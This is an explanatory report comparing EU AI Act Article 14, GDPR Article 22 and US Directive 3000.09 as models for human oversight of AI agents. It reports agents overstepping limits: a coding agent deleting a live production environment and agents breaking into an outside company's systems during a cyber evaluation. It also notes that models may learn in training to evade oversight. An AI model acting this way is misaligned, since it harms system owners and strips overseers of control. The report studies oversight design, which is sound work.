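# Human-oversight requirements in EU and US rules as models for controlling AI agents

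## What AI agents do and where the three requirements come from

Human-oversight requirements reserve a role for a person when a machine acts or decides. Two prominent ones in European Union law are Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers the design of AI systems for sensitive uses, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated decisions about individuals. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 of the Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

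Companies now hand office work, programming and customer service to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human input between them. Agents raise two separate questions. The legal question is whether any of the three texts binds the people who build and use agents. The design question is whether the texts offer a good pattern for controlling agents even where they aren't binding. For example, a weapons directive doesn't apply to an accounts department, but its way of dividing work between a commander and a machine might still be worth copying there.

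### One run, step by step

EU law does not define "AI agent". The European Commission's guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, describes broad agreement that an agent, at a minimum, takes in input from its environment, processes it, and acts in ways that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls. A function call is a structured request, such as "send this text to this address", that a language model writes and ordinary software carries out. A tool call is any such action by an agent on another system. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from instruction to finish.

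In an invented example, a clerk at a wholesaler tells an AI agent to remind every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days overdue. The agent has access to the firm's ledger, bank feed, email and customer records. It plans the steps, then queries the ledger and finds forty invoices. It checks each one against the bank feed and drops six customers who have since paid. It emails the other thirty-four and notes the reminder in each customer's record. After these 109 tool calls, it gives the clerk a summary.

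The result of each call goes back into the model before it produces the next one, so the plan can change during the run. Suppose the agent has already sent a customer the reminder, and when it adds its note to the customer's record, the system returns the whole record, including a complaint that the goods arrived broken. The agent might carry on, send an apology or, if its tools allow it, issue a credit, and the clerk's instruction doesn't settle which. Agents routinely face such choices, unlike a program that sends reminders by a fixed rule, and nobody can list them all when the run begins.

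A human could stand at several points in the run:

- **Before the run.** A manager can give advance authorisation, an approval that fixes the task, the tools, the limits and the duration: reminders only, no credits, at most fifty emails, finished by noon.
- **Before a tool call.** The software can hold a call until somebody approves it. The human is then in the loop, which means that the system waits for a human before acting. If the software holds every call, the clerk must approve 109 of them; if it holds only the emails and the changes to records, 68.
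- **During the run.** The agent can act while the clerk watches a log and is able to intervene. The human is then on the loop. This costs less time than approving each call, but the clerk has to notice the bad email before the next ones follow it.
- **After the result.** The clerk can read the summary, open a few of the emails and correct a record. No review at this point calls back a message that a customer has read.

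The overseer is the person whose task is to watch, correct or stop the system. In a small firm, this may be the clerk who gave the instruction, while a bank might employ someone solely for this task.

Putting a person at one of these points does not guarantee that the person checks the agent's work. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A clerk who has approved fifty harmless reminders will be tempted to approve the next one unread, even though it may be the one to the customer with the broken goods. EU lawmakers named automation bias in Article 14, which describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a system.

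### Where the three texts come from

The AI Act is the newest of the three, and the only one that deals with AI in general. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 on 13 June 2024. As a regulation, it is binding in every member state without further national legislation. It is product-safety law, like the EU's rules on machinery and toys, which require manufacturers to make a product safe before selling it. The same approach appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text of 27 July 2026, where the measures for human oversight of a system come "before it is placed on the market or put into service" and must cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose.

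Article 14 addresses a wider range of harms than most product law. The oversight it requires is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it covers systems that discriminate as well as systems that injure. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, those whose intended use is on the Act's lists. It is already law, but the European Commission says the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

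The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is binding law of the same rank and has applied since May 2018. It protects people whose personal data others process, so its rule on automation focuses on the person affected by a decision. Article 22 gives that person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained an earlier version of this rule. Recital 71, whose UK version is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 71 UK GDPR*, illustrates the harm with the automatic refusal of online credit and online recruitment without any human intervention.

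Article 22 allows the automated decisions it covers if the person expressly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorises them, according to *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Even then, safeguards are required, which may include a right to human intervention. Lawyers have argued over whether the article is a prohibition or a right. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that a prohibition would bind the controller (the body that decides why and how to process the data) from the start, while a right would take effect when the individual invokes it. The choice matters a good deal for an agent that handles thousands of applications in a night, since most applicants will never invoke a right. The United Kingdom has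 since replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*.

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Defense Department order, not legislation. The department first issued it on 21 November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the leader of the 2012 drafting group, presents the reissue as the first major update of the policy. An official quoted in a news story from DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing-technology programme, called it "a clarification, not a major change". The official's description is more accurate on human judgment, since the central sentence of the Department of Defense (2012) text reappears in 2023 with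 "shall" changed to "will". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the decision to keep this wording as a missed opportunity to resolve its ambiguity.

The department said in its press release *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* that the directive was meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive's glossary defines these as uses of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It lists causes of failure including human error, coding errors and jamming, and adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

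The same glossary classifies weapons in terms close to those used for agents. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected, which puts the operator in the loop for that choice. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects targets itself, but an operator can intervene to end the engagement, which puts the operator on the loop. If an autonomous weapon system lacks such supervision, a human can exercise control only before activation, and the nearest equivalent for agents is advance authorisation.

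The directive is internal policy, so it binds only the department's own organisations. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the US government has no policy on autonomous weapons that covers all its agencies. The department's deputy secretary may also waive the senior review that the directive requires for certain autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, that would put review requirements for such weapons into statute.

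The president can also have the text rewritten. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of adopting AI faster. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no update had appeared in public by early October 2026, so the January 2023 version is still the latest available.

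### Three requirements on three different things

The three rules impose different kinds of requirements. The AI Act requires that a system can be overseen, the GDPR restricts decisions in which no human took part, and the directive requires that weapons allow human judgment over force.

An employer could buy a recruiting agent with a readable display, a full log and a stop button, then let it reject applicants overnight with nobody at the screen. The agent may well have the design that Article 14 calls for, but it is still making decisions without a human, which are the subject of Article 22 of the GDPR. Conversely, a manager could read every application and make every decision with advice from a system that nobody can interpret or interrupt. That system falls short of Article 14 even though a human makes the decisions. A commander who activates a defensive weapon for one area and one night,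 knowing what it will do there, may satisfy the directive by exercising judgment before the weapon finds a target.

### Texts for other machines

None of these texts was written for AI agents. The directive was written with missiles, drones and air defences in mind, and it excludes cyberspace capabilities and every system that is not a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no publicly known case of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general models, operating within an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that the directive's definitions now need to cover the software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the force.

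The European Commission holds that agents need no category of their own under the AI Act, because the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them, though it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Even if the Act can apply to agents, it remains open whether Article 14 makes sense for them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that it does, because Article 14 presupposes that an overseer can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions, and both are hard to arrange for agents. The wholesaler's run supports this objection only in part. A clerk could stop the run between two emails and could delete a mistaken note, but could not unsend a reminder. How far the objection applies depends on the tools an agent has.

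Human oversight becomes harder when agents hand work to other agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts a system that shows one result to one reviewer with a chain of delegating agents whose intermediate outputs no human sees. It cites the US standards agency NIST, which started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and reportedly considers meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes practically impossible. According to the paper, it is still undecided whether Article 14 already permits something slower, such as an audit after the event, or whether the EU would have to amend the requirement.

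## Which agents the three requirements reach

The wholesaler's agent that emails overdue customers probably falls under none of the three oversight requirements. Payment reminders are not on the AI Act's lists, a reminder doesn't change the customer's legal position, and the agent isn't a weapon. But if the agent also decided which customers may keep buying on credit, and some of them were self-employed, both EU texts might apply.

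### The AI Act

Four questions decide whether an agent needs the design that Article 14 requires:

1. Is the agent an AI system?
2. Is its intended purpose on one of the Act's two high-risk lists?
3. If the purpose is on the list of sensitive uses, does the exception in Article 6(3) release the system?
4. Do the high-risk rules apply yet?

Nearly every agent is an AI system. The definition in Article 3(1) covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that an agent meets every element, since its tool calls can influence such environments. The European Commission adds that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, and that its interface usually makes the whole an AI system. The Act has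 separate rules for models and systems. A start-up that builds a hiring agent on another company's model is the provider of the system, so it is responsible for meeting Article 14. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up with this year's amendments, shows that the Act applies to anyone who markets AI systems in the EU, so neither company is exempt if it is based elsewhere.

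High-risk status depends on what the system is for. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an independent assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. To be high-risk by this second route, an agent must be intended for a use named under one of these areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation on 19 May, treat these uses as a closed list.

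The provider defines a system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and must classify the system before selling it or putting it into service. Adding a human doesn't change the class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file. The European Commission describes human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider can't use it to leave the category.

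Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. The provider must show that its system does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or only prepares an assessment. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that files university applications by level of study could qualify, but one that labels the documents in a case "useful" or "less useful" could not, because the label is already a judgment on the case. Providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify, under the supervision of national authorities. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate such things as their finances, reliability or performance at work.

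Few agents with a listed purpose will fit this exception. The European Commission would assess linked components, expressly including agents that work together, as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. An employer that split its software into one agent that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that books interviews could not claim the exception for the first. A booking tool that runs separately and has no effect on who gets an interview could still qualify. One sentence in the draft goes further and denies the exception to any part of an agentic system, without repeating the condition that the whole system must serve a high-risk purpose. The omission is probably a drafting error, since a tool that finds duplicate files does not become riskier when an agent uses it.

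The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules were delayed partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow, according to European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

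High-risk systems already on the market have longer to comply. According to the European Commission's draft, which still gives the original cut-off date for this rule, the Act applies to these systems only after a significant change in their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This grace period could be short for agents, because providers often replace the model inside an agent, and a new model may well count as a significant change.

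### General-purpose agents

A credit-scoring program has one purpose, which its provider can describe in advance. A general-purpose agent with a browser, an email account and access to files can order stationery and then rank job applicants, with no change to its software. The user chooses the purpose, but under the Act the description that counts is the one the provider wrote before that choice.

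*Regulating AI Agents* treats it as unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing a harmless purpose, or whether authorities may consider how people actually use the agent. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the presentation promotes such uses. For example, an agent would be high-risk if its provider's terms prohibit recruitment but its website shows the agent sorting CVs.

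If the final guidelines keep this position, any agent sold as able to do everything will be high-risk for all its customers, even a clerk who uses it only to send reminders. Providers can prevent this by clearly excluding the listed uses in all their materials, and most probably will. Many agents may then be sold with documents that prohibit recruitment and credit scoring, although the software can still do both.

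The Commission's reasoning is also open to challenge. Article 3 treats foreseeable use outside the stated purpose as misuse. The provider of a high-risk system must guard against such misuse, but misuse does not make a system high-risk. The draft guidelines instead use foreseeability to widen the purpose itself. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively. Its separate guidance on agents is only preliminary.

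Responsibility can also move to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that modifies a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that sets up a general-purpose agent to screen applicants, against the provider's instructions, might therefore have to answer for the design of software it didn't build. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must help such a company, for instance by disclosing known failure modes. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this duty does not apply if the provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A provider that relies on such a clause to stay out of the high-risk category may therefore also be free from helping a customer who ignores it. It is also unclear whether merely giving an agent a new instruction "modifies" its purpose, and the Commission is preparing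 further guidelines on Article 25.

### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR sets conditions rather than listing uses. It applies only if somebody processes personal data and this leads to a decision about a person that has legal or similarly significant effects. The decision must also be solely automated, which depends on how much a human contributed.

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable individual, so an agent that opens a mailbox or a customer database almost always processes some. The main exception for everyday use is purely personal or household activity, such as having an agent sort family photographs.

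Most tool calls involve no decision about a person. When an agent summarises a customer's emails or finds a free hour in her calendar, it processes her data, so the rest of the GDPR applies, but Article 22 does not. Article 22 also covers only decisions with legal or "similarly significant" effects. Terminating a customer's contract has a legal effect because it changes her rights, while sending her a payment reminder does not. Recital 71 gives refusals of credit and job applications as examples of similarly significant effects, since the applicant loses an opportunity even though no existing right changes.

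Because Article 22 has no list of covered uses, it can reach agents that the high-risk rules miss. For example, a private landlord might use an agent to reject every applicant who owns a dog. Annex III does not name choosing tenants by their pets as a use, but being automatically refused a home may well be significant enough for Article 22.

If a recruiter makes a genuine decision on each applicant, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the agent that ranked the applicants is still high-risk under the AI Act.

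### The directive

Directive 3000.09 applies if a part of the Defense Department develops, buys or uses a weapon system with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The department didn't define "weapon system" in the directive but referred to its general dictionary of military terms. The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms, and systems that are not weapons. For example, it doesn't cover a drone that only takes photographs, even if the drone flies autonomously.

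The Department of Defense requires room for human judgment in both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon's degree of autonomy does affect whether it needs the additional senior review.

### Military use, research and testing

The AI Act and the directive rarely apply to the same system, because Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, the Act does apply to an image-recognition system that a company sells to both an army and a police force. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, and its recitals give national security as an example.

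A European army's targeting agent can fall outside the AI Act under these exclusions and also outside Directive 3000.09, which binds only the Pentagon. Its government would still have to follow the law of war and any national policy it has adopted.

Article 2 of the AI Act also exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research, along with research, testing and development before a system's release. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. A company can therefore test an unfinished hiring agent on invented applicants without designing it for the human oversight Article 14 requires, but it cannot rely on this exemption once it tests the agent on real ones. The GDPR has no equivalent exemption for product testing, so an agent that rejects real people during a trial can trigger Article 22. The directive covers weapons from design and development onwards.

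### Five agents

The table assumes that private companies in the EU run the loan, hiring, coding and cyber-testing agents, and that the Defense Department runs the targeting agent.

| Agent | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan agent: approves or refuses consumer loans | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if no human takes a meaningful part | No |
| Hiring agent: screens, ranks and rejects applicants | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if no human takes a meaningful part | No |
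| Coding agent: writes, tests and releases software | No, if its provider excludes high-risk uses | No | No |
| Cyber-testing agent: attacks a client's network to find weaknesses | No, if its provider excludes high-risk uses | No | No |
| Targeting agent: proposes targets to an operator | No | No | Only as part of a weapon system |

Whether the loan agent is high-risk depends on who the borrower is. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, and such an evaluation is also profiling, so the exception does not apply. An agent that assesses only companies is not high-risk. The European Commission takes the same view of assessing an owner who backs a company's loan, reasoning that the company is the main beneficiary. But the owner's finances are still personal data. If an agent refuses the loan because of them, the owner could argue that Article 22 applies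 even though the high-risk rules do not.

For agents used in hiring, *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists both the high-risk rules and Article 22 as triggers, and the only way to avoid the high-risk rules is to give the agent a different task. Even checking recruiters' work may not be different enough. In one European Commission example, a system compares hiring decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies. That task might normally qualify for an exception to the high-risk rules, but this system doesn't qualify because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which is profiling.

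A coding agent stays outside all three requirements even though it can do great damage. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Such an outage does not make a coding agent high-risk, because that classification depends on the agent's purpose, not the harm it causes. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a coding agent is still subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, if its code goes into such products. The table's condition about excluded uses matters here, since an agent that can write and run any program can also write one that scores applicants.

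The cyber-testing agent may attack a power company's network, but it does not fall under the AI Act's critical infrastructure category. Annex III covers only safety components in that category, and Recital 55 says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. The agent may read passwords and private emails, so the GDPR's general duties apply, but its human-oversight requirement does not, because the agent makes no decision about the owners of that data. If the Defense Department ran the same agent, the directive would not apply because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. None of the three texts therefore requires a human to oversee an agent whose job is to break into computers. This gap is serious because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation.

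The targeting agent is the hardest to classify. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that use autonomy to find, track and prioritise potential targets for an operator. If the agent does this inside a missile battery's control system, the directive and its human-judgment standard apply. If it gives the same advice from a headquarters computer, as a list that officers pass on to pilots, the department could classify it as a planning tool rather than a weapon system, and the standard might not apply. CSIS wants the definitions to cover such software for this reason.

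### Other duties, and the model underneath

Agents outside the three oversight requirements are still regulated. The AI Act's prohibitions, which cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, apply to agents of any class. Its transparency rules have been enforceable since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. They require chatbots, for example, to disclose that they are AI. A customer who receives an agent's message may therefore have a right to know that a machine wrote it, but no right to have a human check it.

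The most demanding duties for a coding or cyber-testing agent fall on the maker of the underlying model. Providers of general-purpose models have had obligations since August 2025. Stricter ones apply to models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. A model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it designates the model, so the features that make a model suitable for agents can also bring it under the stricter rules.

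Under a voluntary Code of Practice, these providers must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they test the model with the tools it would have as part of an agent, and must restrict or withhold it if they find the risk unacceptable. The paper also says that following the code creates a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act. According to European Parliament Research, only following formal harmonised standards creates that presumption, which matches the Act's wording. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

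These duties apply when the model's maker decides whether to release it and with what safeguards, well before any single run. The maker doesn't know which network a customer's agent will attack next month or who will be monitoring it. The company that builds the agent knows more about this but has fewer duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe that only model providers must address the risk that criminals misuse an agent, while agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements.

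## What the EU AI Act demands of providers, deployers and overseers

The AI Act divides oversight of a high-risk agent between the provider, which must design a system that people can oversee (Article 14), and the deployer, which must put suitable people in charge of it (Article 26). The overseers have no duties of their own under either article, because the Act regulates the companies that build and use a system, not their staff. A recruiter who accepts everything a hiring agent recommends does not breach the Act herself, though her employer may.

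A company that builds a hiring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it must meet both sets of duties. Article 99 caps fines for breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties, but the European Commission's consolidated text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

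### Designing a system that people can oversee

Article 14(1) requires the system to be designed, with suitable interfaces, so that natural persons can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Thorough testing before release therefore doesn't replace oversight once an agent is working. Because the overseers must be natural persons, another AI system can help them by flagging problems but can't take their place.

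The interface has to suit the people overseeing the system. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of an imaginary system that awards social aid in a non-binding guide. The officials in charge should see, in ordinary language, whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. The technicians need the same information in technical form. A raw log of tool calls might be enough for the technicians, but the officials would learn very little from it.

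Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight is therefore meant largely for the risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements, and the provider has to identify those risks. If tests show that a hiring agent undervalues people who have taken career breaks, the overseer needs a way to find such people among the rejected applicants, which a stop button would not provide.

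Oversight measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article has no scale for this, so the provider must justify its choice case by case. An agent that sends rejections itself needs stronger controls than one that drafts a shortlist for a recruiter to edit. Context matters too, since a recruiter can read every file if the agent handles 50 applications a month but not if it handles 50,000. AESIA adds that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding its other checks must be. Greater autonomy calls for more oversight but also makes oversight harder, so a provider may have to compensate by limiting what the agent can do.

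The provider can build oversight measures into the system, leave them to the deployer, or do both. For example, it could program its hiring agent to hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or it could instruct employers to have a recruiter reread 50 rejected applications every Friday. Either way, the provider must identify the measure before it sells the system, so a general instruction to "ensure appropriate oversight" is not enough. The built-in hold is more reliable, because the Friday review depends on an employer that may be short of staff. Article 14 calls for built-in measures "when technically feasible", but it also allows "either one or both" types, so it doesn't clearly oblige a provider to build in everything it can.

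The case for built-in measures is stronger for agents because a language model may have learned ways of evading oversight in training. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore recommends imposing oversight on the agent from outside instead of merely instructing it to comply. An agent instructed in its prompt to wait for approval might still send an email, but it can't if the email server rejects every message that a recruiter hasn't approved. Recital 73 of the Act supports this approach by calling for operational constraints that the system cannot override.

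### Five abilities for the overseer

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The provider must supply the system in a way that makes this possible, "as appropriate and proportionate".

**Understand and monitor.** The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results. The provider therefore has to document the system's limits and supply a display that shows problems. If a provider has tested its hiring agent only on CVs in German and English, it should say so in the instructions, and the display could flag every CV in another language. If the agent usually rejects 60% of applicants and one morning rejects 95%, the overseer should be able to see the jump and look for its cause, such as a job advert the agent misread.

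**Awareness of automation bias.** The article requires only that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias. It does not require the provider to eliminate it. A warning on the login screen would be the simplest way to comply. AESIA recommends training and a forced-error mode, in which the software deliberately shows wrong results to test whether people accept them. The aid system could, for example, recommend refusing a family that plainly qualifies. An official who confirmed the refusal would then learn that she had not been checking. The provider must prevent these planted errors from reaching real families.

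The overseer needs to be able to **interpret the output**. If a hiring agent gives an applicant a score of 62, the overseer needs to know whether this is a predicted chance of success in the job, a rank among the applicants or a measure of how closely the CV matches the advert. The provider has to explain the score and supply tools for examining it. AESIA suggests giving a general explanation before the details, adapting the language to the reader and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. If the display shows that one more year of experience would have raised the score to 75, the recruiter can judge whether that year matters for the job.

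The overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A manager's power to cancel the whole product at the end of the year is therefore not enough. A recruiter could, for example, read the applications for one unusual vacancy herself, ignore a score she distrusts, or put a low-ranked applicant on the interview list. Reversing goes further, because the output may already have had an effect. If the agent has closed an application, the provider must supply a function that reopens it. With an agent, it is also unclear whether "output" means the final result or each tool call.

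**Intervene or stop.** The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". The provider has to work out what a safe state is for its product. AESIA's second example is an insulin pump that could give the wrong dose because of a faulty sensor. Switching the pump off could also harm a patient who depends on it, so a safe halt might mean returning to a fixed dose set by a doctor and sounding an alarm. For a hiring agent, it might mean finishing the current record, holding all unsent messages and listing the applicants who have already received one.

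### Two people for one biometric match

In one case, remote biometric identification, Article 14 forbids action until humans have confirmed the system's output. Such a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, usually at a distance and without their participation. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

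Suppose a football club lawfully uses cameras to look for banned fans. If the system flags a spectator, the stewards can't turn him away until two trained people have each compared the images and confirmed the match. The provider must design measures that ensure this, such as software that sends no alert to the gate until it has recorded both confirmations. Under Recital 73, one of the two people may be the person operating the system, and the two may work for different organisations. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify both of them.

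The rule doesn't cover a system whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. AESIA distinguishes this kind of verification from identification by the size of the database, contrasting a search through an entire population with a comparison against a limited set of people. This could mislead the football club, whose list may contain only 300 names. Searching a crowd for 300 people is still identification, because the spectators haven't claimed an identity for the system to confirm.

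The exception to the second check covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, and applies only where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. But in these areas a false match can make someone lose their freedom or their chance of asylum. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) still prohibits them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

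This two-person rule is the only one in Article 14 that always puts humans in the loop. A company could copy it for an agent's most dangerous tool calls, and many companies already require two signatures for large payments.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A recruiter who knows how to judge applicants has part of the competence she needs, but may still need training on what the agent's scores mean. She lacks authority if she must ask a manager before overruling the agent, and support if her employer gives her ten seconds per file or nobody answers when she reports a fault.

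Article 26 lets the deployer decide how to organise its staff and resources when it carries out the measures the provider has specified. AESIA recommends that training end with an assessment of what people have learned, and that the provider give the deployer a governance guide to adapt to its own organisation.

Besides choosing the overseers, the deployer has other duties that bear on oversight. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, these include following the provider's instructions and making sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The data duty covers only input the deployer controls. An employer that gives its hiring agent ten-year-old job descriptions can't rely on the overseer to correct every result.

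Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to believe that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Suspension is a bigger step than using the stop button. A recruiter might stop one run because the agent has misread a job advert, then restart it an hour later. If she finds that the agent systematically marks down women, her employer must suspend its use. The employer therefore needs a procedure for quickly passing a recruiter's discovery to somebody who can order the suspension.

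Finally, the deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If a rejected applicant complains after five months, the employer can use the logs to reconstruct what happened. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. When an agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the logs, and it must keep those it controls. Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't specify that every tool call must be logged. An agent's log might therefore record that it rejected an applicant without showing which documents it opened first.

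### What the Act leaves open

Apart from the biometric rule, neither article requires a human to approve each output, so the overseer of a hiring agent can be on the loop instead. The Act sets no minimum share of outputs that somebody must check, no maximum number of agents per overseer and no deadline for responding to an alarm.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers further discretion. A tool that sorts applications into folders may need a simpler display than an insulin pump. But the phrase qualifies only the five abilities in paragraph 4, not paragraph 1, so a provider can't use it to justify selling a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee.

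Commentators disagree on whether a human must be present. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human can override the system, not that a human is present. AESIA accepts that people often can't or shouldn't take part in every decision, but it insists on "human presence at some point in the process". Articles 14 and 26 together largely settle the disagreement. Bauer is right that Article 14 is about design, and a provider can't supply staff to oversee the system for its customers. But Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers and monitor the system, so a deployer that leaves a high-risk agent entirely unattended breaks the Act even if the override works.

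### Must oversight work, or only be possible?

The meaning of "effectively" is harder to settle. Suppose a provider tests its hiring agent with twenty trained recruiters, who all have a clear display, an explanation of each score and a working override button. The provider plants 50 wrong rejections among several thousand correct ones, and the recruiters catch five. This design passes if effective oversight only has to be possible, but fails if oversight has to reduce the risk in practice.

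Much of the wording supports the weaker requirement. Article 14 requires that people "can" oversee the system and that the overseer be "enabled" to do certain things. The European Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, also refers to what humans must be able to do. A practical argument supports the weaker requirement too, since a provider must show that it complies before it sells the system, when it can't yet know how carefully its customers' employees will work.

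On the other hand, the word "effectively" would add nothing if a working stop button were enough. Under paragraph 4, the overseer must be able to "properly" understand the system, "duly" monitor it and "correctly" interpret its output. The reference to automation bias shows that the legislators knew people with the power to overrule a machine may fail to use it. Oversight that misses nine errors in ten does little to achieve the stated aim of preventing or minimising risks.

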